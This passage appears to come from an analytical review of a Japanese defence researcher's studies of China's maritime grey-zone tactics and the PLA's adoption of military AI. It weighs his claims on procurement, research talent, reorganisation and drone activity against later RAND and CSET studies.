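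He did not expect the dilemma to stop the PLA. He thought that until it could match the United States overall, it would seek partial superiority in space and cyberspace to make American intervention in a local war riskier. He advised Japan to strengthen its own defences and its alliance with the United States in these fields and in AI, while keeping up a strategic dialogue with China.

When the report came out, he described another difficulty to The Japan Times. China's military innovation was progressing, but going further required combat experience, which the PLA lacks. He said the PLA was making up for this with practical training and might also use new technology in activities unlikely to escalate, such as patrols. It had already begun to do so in the East and South China Seas. The patrols therefore serve to build experience as well as to press China's claims. They can't replace combat,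 however, since a coast guard vessel or an unarmed drone rarely meets an opponent trying to destroy it.

### The 2023 edition: the cognitive domain

Two years later, *NIDS China Security Report 2023* (Yamaguchi, Yatsuzuka and Momma 2022) covered China's use of means short of war, with one chapter on the cognitive domain and another on the maritime grey zone. Yatsuzuka did not contribute to the chapter on the cognitive domain, which Yamaguchi wrote except for a case study of Taiwan by Momma. Yamaguchi also wrote the introduction and the conclusions.

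Yamaguchi treats cognitive operations as an extension of the PLA's older psychological warfare. He cites a three-step scale from *PLA Daily*: hiding one's actions from the enemy, feeding it false information to steer its decisions, and directly manipulating how its commanders think. PLA authors connect the last step with AI. Yamaguchi warns that the PLA had not officially adopted these ideas or set up units to carry them out. He also doubts that Chinese agencies can judge their own success, because the effects are hard to measure and officials tend to exaggerate them.

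Momma's Taiwanese case shows how hard it is to measure influence. In one poll, the share of Taiwanese respondents who did not believe that the United States would join a war over Taiwan rose from 28.5 per cent in October 2021 to 55.9 per cent by March 2022. A Chinese state newspaper had been telling Taiwanese readers that they couldn't count on Washington, but in the same period Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States sent no troops. Momma does not claim that the newspaper changed people's views.

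### Fishermen, coast guards and the grey zone

Yatsuzuka wrote the third chapter, except for a part by Yamaguchi on how Chinese agencies coordinate at sea. He returns to the idea from Commentary 105 that Beijing uses its coast guard and maritime militia to press claims without starting a battle, and explains how this works.

The Chinese government does not use the term "grey zone", which entered Japanese and American policy documents around 2010. Yatsuzuka distinguishes it from "hybrid warfare", which mixes military and other means and can include open fighting. In China's case, the coast guard and militia apply the pressure, while the navy stays behind them as a deterrent. Each step is too small to justify a war, but over the years they can change who controls an area.

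The maritime militia takes orders from the military, the government and the party. Local governments help pay for fuel, repairs and training. The militia can do work that might cause a crisis if the navy did it, would cost the coast guard too much, and requires equipment that ordinary fishermen lack. Foreign crews can't easily tell a militia boat from a fishing boat, which slows their response. For the same reason, Yatsuzuka can only list incidents in which the militia was allegedly involved.

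He argues that the militia can either calm or inflame a dispute, depending on the opponent. Against the US Navy, it lets Beijing object without sending warships, as when Chinese boats obstructed the surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009. Against a weaker country, it can provoke a military response that China then uses to justify its own. Chinese fishing boats behaved provocatively around the Paracel Islands in 1974, before China took the islands from South Vietnam.

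China's coast guard has grown quickly. It had 40 large patrol vessels, of 1,000 tons or more, in 2012 and 132 in 2021, while Japan's coast guard went from 51 to 70. Some of the Chinese ships are former navy frigates that still carry their guns. Yatsuzuka worries that neighbours will arm their own coast guards in response. Both sides could then use much more force and still call it policing, so the grey zone would include clashes closer to war. It is also unclear under Chinese law how the coast guard moves between its police and wartime duties.

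The chapter ends by comparing China's conduct in the South China Sea with its conduct around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. In the South China Sea, China uses the coast guard, militia and civilian ships together to stop Southeast Asian countries from fishing and drilling. Around the Senkakus, the coast guard takes the lead and its visits have become routine. Large numbers of fishing boats appeared there in 1978 and 2016, but this doesn't happen daily. Yatsuzuka suggests that Japanese patrols, a fisheries agreement and the American commitment to defend the islands may have limited China's options. The comparison fits his explanation but can't prove it, since the two seas also differ in size, the number of claimants and what each side already controls.

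China's control over the militia is far from complete. In a 2015 Chinese survey, 46 per cent of members wanted only the political standing that came with membership, and neither understood nor carried out their duties. The government has been fitting fishing boats with terminals for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, partly to track the boats. In Hainan, the province that administers most of China's claims in the South China Sea, a crew that switches off the terminal without permission during the closed season faces a 5,000 yuan fine.

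### How others have read the reports

Newspapers tend to credit these findings to the institute as a whole. When the 2023 edition came out on 25 November 2022, The Japan Times (2022) reported a warning from the Defense Ministry's think tank that Beijing wanted to constantly create grey-zone situations while avoiding military clashes. That wording comes from the joint summary and Yamaguchi's conclusions, but much of the argument behind it is in Yatsuzuka's chapter.

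In Taiwan, the Institute for National Defense and Security Research reviewed the series in April 2021 alongside the Pentagon's annual report on China, Taiwan's own assessments and Beijing's white papers. The collection's editors considered the American, Japanese and Taiwanese reports more useful than China's (Ou, Lin et al., 2021). They summarise a review in which Wang Tsun-Yen connects the series' themes with changes in Japan's defence policy. For example, Japan's 2018 defence guidelines stressed space, cyberspace and electronic warfare, and the edition that Yatsuzuka led took up space and cyberspace two years later. Wang therefore also reads the series as a guide to how Japan sees China.

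In the preface to the 2021 edition, Momma writes that it gives only the views of the individual researchers, not those of the government, the ministry or even NIDS. The English edition of 2023 has a similar notice, as does the Chinese one by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Wang's reading is compatible with these notices, since a theme can follow government policy while the findings remain the researchers' own.

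Japanese officers use the reports as a source on Chinese thinking. Takagi (2023), in *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?*, cites Yatsuzuka's introduction to the 2021 edition for the claim that Chinese researchers "insist" AI will let the PLA overtake the American military. Yatsuzuka wrote only that the PLA thinks it may be able to do so, and he was referring to several technologies besides AI. His source was a single issue of *PLA Daily* from May 2018.

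## His 2025 assessment of China's military AI

Three days before the Communist Party's 20th congress opened in October 2022, *The Strategist* published Yatsuzuka's *China faces major challenges in achieving goal of global technological pre-eminence*, which describes China's research as having advanced further than its industry. It cites a Japanese government institute's ranking of countries by their share of the world's most-cited scientific papers, in which China rose from 13th in 1998–2000 to first in 2018–20, surpassing its target of the top five. China had also aimed to make 70 per cent of its semiconductors at home by 2025, but one estimate put the share at less than 20 per cent. Income from intellectual property was 0.1 per cent of China's trade, compared with 5 per cent for the United States.

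A week later he examined Xi Jinping's speech to the congress in *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), also in *The Strategist*. At the previous congress, in 2017, Xi had called on the PLA to speed up military intelligentization. This time he asked it to continue the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Yatsuzuka found this "somewhat more moderate", and curious, since the PLA was supposed to have finished mechanizing by 2020. Perhaps some officers wanted to complete the older programmes first, or the services were competing for money. Xi was more definite about drones, calling for unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. But he also told the PLA to study the characteristics of intelligentized warfare, and Yatsuzuka inferred that its leaders had not yet decided how to fight such a war.

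Xi didn't mention military-civil fusion. According to Yatsuzuka, the party stopped using the phrase in official documents in 2019 because of foreign backlash, but was continuing the policy under the name "integrated national strategic system and capacity".

On 19 April 2024 the Chinese government announced that it was breaking up the Strategic Support Force, which Yatsuzuka had once expected to be the core of an AI-driven war effort. The PLA divided it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which provides networks for joint operations. Three days later he gave two explanations in *New Chinese reform addresses overlaps, reflects challenge of military control* (2024), also published in *The Strategist*. The old force's space and network departments had overlapping missions, and part of the Joint Staff Department duplicated some of the force's work. The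 other likely reason was corruption, since the press had reported investigations of the force's commander, Ju Qiansheng, and the head of its space department. Yatsuzuka thought the change would reduce duplication and improve the PLA's ability to fight, but he saw no change of direction in Xi's military programme.

He brought these subjects together in the commentary of 24 January 2025 for the Nakasone Peace Institute. Yatsuzuka begins by explaining why it is hard to tell how far the PLA has got. The party and the military are secretive, and much AI has both civilian and military uses, so it is often unclear what counts as military AI. He therefore looks at four things: what leaders say, how strong China is in research and talent, what the PLA buys, and how it has reorganised. His earlier work on the subject had relied mostly on official and military texts, but the sections on research and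 contracts add figures that other institutes had collected.

### Game changer or aid to efficiency

Chinese officials and officers disagree on what AI is for. Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, said it would fundamentally change how the PLA organises its units, equips them and fights. A February 2022 article in *PLA Daily* describes military intelligentization much more modestly, as using AI and related technologies to make individual soldiers, equipment and organisations work more rationally and efficiently. Yatsuzuka calls AI a "game changer" in the first view and an "enabler" in the second, and suggests that the disagreement may come from the different outlooks of strategists and the people who run operations.

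He then argues that Xi's commitment has grown, because Xi referred to intelligentization more often in 2022 than in 2017. This is hard to reconcile with his October 2022 article, which found the newer wording more moderate. Both observations are accurate, but the one about wording is more useful, because Xi's change from "accelerate" to "integrated development" affects what the PLA is supposed to do. The number of mentions shows only that the subject remained important.

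The commentary also contains two date errors. It places Liu's remark at the party congress of October 2017, but its footnote leads to an article from March of that year, so Liu spoke before Xi's call, not in response to it. In the conclusion, Yatsuzuka dates the same congress to 2019 and writes that more than five years have passed since then, when more than seven had. The second error matters because he concludes that it may be too early to identify anything distinctively Chinese in the PLA's use of AI, which is harder to accept after seven years than after five.

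Later evidence mostly fits the "enabler" view. In March 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers connected with the PLA, along with statements by senior officers. Many of the articles are about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of machines, with no concrete applications. They did find reports from army, navy and air force units that were already using AI in logistics, to manage warehouses.

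This difference partly reflects what China publishes. Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as AI in logistics. There are also signs of work beyond theory. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200. That is a larger demonstration than the one with 67 drones in 2016 that Yatsuzuka had mentioned in Commentary 105, although it was still run by researchers.

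### Strong research, departing researchers

To compare research, Yatsuzuka uses a tracker from ASPI, the Australian institute where he had been a visiting fellow, which ranks countries by their output of papers in the most-cited 10 per cent. From 2018 to 2022, China led in seven of ten fields in AI, computing and communications, and the United States led in three. He concludes that China's academic research is already level with America's, but adds that this does not directly show military use. His October 2022 article gives another reason for caution, since China was already producing the most influential papers while depending on others for chips.

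The largest gap in the 2025 commentary is that it does not discuss chips, since large AI models need many advanced processors for training and use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, examined thousands of the PLA's requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. It reports evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced chips designed in the United States and using language models trained on American processors. A fifth test, of computing power, would probably have made Yatsuzuka's assessment more pessimistic about supply, though the requests also show that the PLA was trying to get round the problem.

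Yatsuzuka is more interested in people. He uses figures from MacroPolo, a think tank of the American Paulson Institute, to show that China both produces and loses the most leading AI researchers. Nearly half of the world's top talent at undergraduate level comes from China, and nearly half of that group goes abroad for graduate study, mainly to the United States. Nearly half of the Chinese students who earn doctorates abroad find work where they studied.

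However, between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, the share of top researchers who came from China rose, and the share who worked there rose rapidly. Most of those working in China were at universities and research institutes, while in the United States companies were major employers. Yatsuzuka suggests that Xi's tight control of society and his government's wariness of large language models may make a job at a Chinese AI company seem risky.

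Even if he is right about the companies, the PLA may not lose much, because Chinese universities and institutes also work for the military. Another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), reports that among organisations that won at least two AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, research institutions won 423 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 of these, and seven universities with close links to the defence industry won 114. Language models also spread despite the official wariness. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes how models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek came into wide use in the public and private sectors, including in the PLA, during 2025.

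A military also needs people who can use AI, and Yatsuzuka's figures cover only those who can build it. PLA authors worry about how well their personnel can use it. Wang and colleagues found articles calling for standard AI courses, collections of teaching cases and more practice with AI systems. One PLA instructor argued that a model can't take responsibility for an action, so officers have to ask it the right questions and understand its limits. The PLA has long complained of officers who can't judge a situation or make a decision independently. AI might help them, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

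### What the PLA buys

Yatsuzuka relies on CSET's October 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* for information on contracts. CSET collected 18,354 public equipment contracts awarded by the PLA and state-owned defence companies between April and November 2020. It searched the titles for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", which gave 523 results, and removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 per cent of the total.

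AI's share was low partly because most of the 18,354 contracts came from state-owned companies and other bodies outside the PLA's main services. Among the services, about one contract in 20 involved AI. CSET also thought the most expensive projects were probably secret. The public ones averaged only about $240,000. Of the 343 AI contracts, 121 were for autonomous or intelligent vehicles and 63 for intelligence and surveillance.

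Yatsuzuka draws two conclusions from this data, the first about suppliers. About 60 per cent of suppliers were private companies, and 24.5 per cent were subsidiaries of state-owned companies. No supplier won more than four contracts. He suggests that military-civil fusion may have created a network of innovative firms around the PLA. In the 2021 *China Security Report*, he and Iwamoto had found little competition in the defence industry, so this would be a considerable change.

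He also concludes that the PLA was concentrating its use of AI in space, cyberspace and information warfare. The largest buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned company, with 82 contracts, followed by the Strategic Support Force with 65. He also cites a study in which Chinese institutions accounted for 46 per cent of the research papers on using AI to identify ships in satellite images. Later in the commentary he writes that most military use of AI in 2020 took place in the space sector or the Strategic Support Force. The figures don't support this, because the two buyers had 147 of the 343 contracts, or 43 per cent, and the aerospace company makes missiles as well as satellites. The army had 58 contracts and the navy 51.

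These figures were more than four years old when Yatsuzuka used them, and they predated ChatGPT. McFaul and colleagues have since published a much larger count, covering award notices that the PLA issued from January 2023 to December 2024.

| | CSET, April–November 2020 | McFaul and colleagues, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related awards | 343 | 2,857 |
| Winning suppliers | 273 | 1,560 |
| Suppliers outside the state sector | 60.8% private | 72% with no declared state ownership, among 338 repeat winners |
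| Most awards to one supplier | 4 | 92 (Chinese Academy of Sciences and affiliates) |

The two counts can't be compared to measure growth between 2020 and 2024. For the newer one, McFaul and colleagues covered a longer period, used a language model to sort the notices and credited many subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, so it can't show whether AI now accounts for more than 1.9 per cent of contracts. Within the newer data, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent (they give 16, which does not match their totals).

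Yatsuzuka was right that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of companies. Among the repeat winners, those with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies' contracts were worth $242.9 million in total, against $100.8 million for those with no declared state ownership, and their average contract was worth more than four times as much. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence, and the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation alone won 90 contracts. The new firms have therefore not displaced the old defence industry. Yatsuzuka suggested that military-civil fusion brought them in, but McFaul and colleagues consider it unclear whether the policy is responsible.

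### After the Strategic Support Force

Yatsuzuka's last test is the break-up of the Strategic Support Force, which he views more pessimistically than he did in April 2024. He no longer mentions the benefits of ending duplication and infers three problems for the PLA's use of AI.

He starts with corruption. Ju Qiansheng had disappeared from public view before the break-up and had still not reappeared. Yatsuzuka reasons that if Ju was corrupt, corruption was probably widespread in the force, as it had been in the Rocket Force and the PLA's equipment department, and military intelligentization was probably not going as planned. But one commander's disappearance can't show how far corruption had spread, and a corrupt organisation may still buy working equipment, though at a higher price.

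The next problem is fragmentation. The Strategic Support Force had the task of testing new technology and speeding up the development of new combat capabilities. Yatsuzuka couldn't find this task in any of the three new forces, and he had raised the same question in 2024. If each service now develops AI separately, the PLA could end up with systems that don't work together, which would be a serious fault in a military that wants AI to connect its forces. But the CSET figures he uses suggest that buying was already scattered. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force awarded only 19 per cent of the AI-related contracts, and the army and navy each awarded nearly as many. The break-up may have removed a possible coordinator, but the data doesn't show that the force was coordinating the others.

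Finally, he expects the new forces to have less political weight. The Strategic Support Force's commander had the same grade as the heads of the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force. The commanders of its three successors are a grade lower, so the new forces will probably find it harder to get funding. Yatsuzuka thinks this could slow the PLA's adoption of AI. He also thinks the new forces will have to spend some time building their organisations instead of improving their ability to fight.

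The public contracts show no slowdown so far. The 20 per cent rise in AI-related notices came in the eight months after the PLA dissolved the force. But many of those purchases must have been in preparation before April 2024, so a loss of influence over budgets might only appear in later years.

RAND takes a more favourable view of the same reform. Wang and colleagues list the creation of the Information Support Force among the PLA's first achievements in intelligentization. They also report that in June 2025 the PLA turned a college of the National University of Defense Technology into a separate university under the new force and raised its grade. The university teaches ten subjects, including big data and computer vision, and will train technical officers. Its creation counts against the idea that the new forces have simply lost standing, but a change in education does not strengthen their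 commanders' position in arguments over money. It also does not settle who tests new technology for the PLA as a whole.

Corruption and control at the top remained a problem. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) reports on a workshop held in Singapore in February 2026. One participant said the Central Military Commission was reportedly understaffed after the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January. Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said that PLA intelligence remains divided among branches and agencies, and that much of it goes directly to Xi, which creates bottlenecks. Yatsuzuka did not take part, so Wilder's remarks give some independent support to Yatsuzuka's concern about fragmentation. However, Wilder was discussing intelligence work and did not blame the 2024 reform.

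### Drones near Japan

Yatsuzuka ends the commentary by discussing the effect on Japan. He compiled a chart of Chinese drone flights over the East China Sea from 2012 to the end of 2024, using announcements by the Joint Staff Office of Japan's Ministry of Defense. The chart sorts the flights by model, including the BZK-005, WZ-7, WZ-10 and TB-001, and has a category for unidentified drones, most of which were heading for the Taiwan Strait. He sees the sharp rise in flights in recent years as one sign that China's military intelligentization is reaching the surrounding region.

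The chart is better evidence of the spread of drones than of AI. A person on the ground can fly a drone by remote control, and foreign observers can rarely tell how much it does by itself. Even with the purchase records, CSET had difficulty distinguishing remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. The flights also fit a strategy of steady pressure on other countries, which doesn't depend on AI. In October 2022 Yatsuzuka noticed a new phrase in Xi's speech about using military forces "on a regular basis and in diversified ways", which he took to mean pressure of this kind, kept below the level that might lead to war. Drones suit this strategy because China can send them often without risking a crew.

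Japan responds by scrambling crewed fighters. Yatsuzuka repeats his 2019 warning about misunderstandings, writing that China's new activity increases tension and distrust on the scene and risks a crisis neither side intended.

PLA authors seem less concerned. Wang and colleagues found that they paid little attention to the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, and suggest that the United States and China discuss it in talks between officials or outside experts. The PLA is generally concerned with controlling escalation, but if its authors have not yet applied that concern to AI, Japanese pilots may meet more autonomous drones before the PLA has worked out how those drones should behave in an incident.
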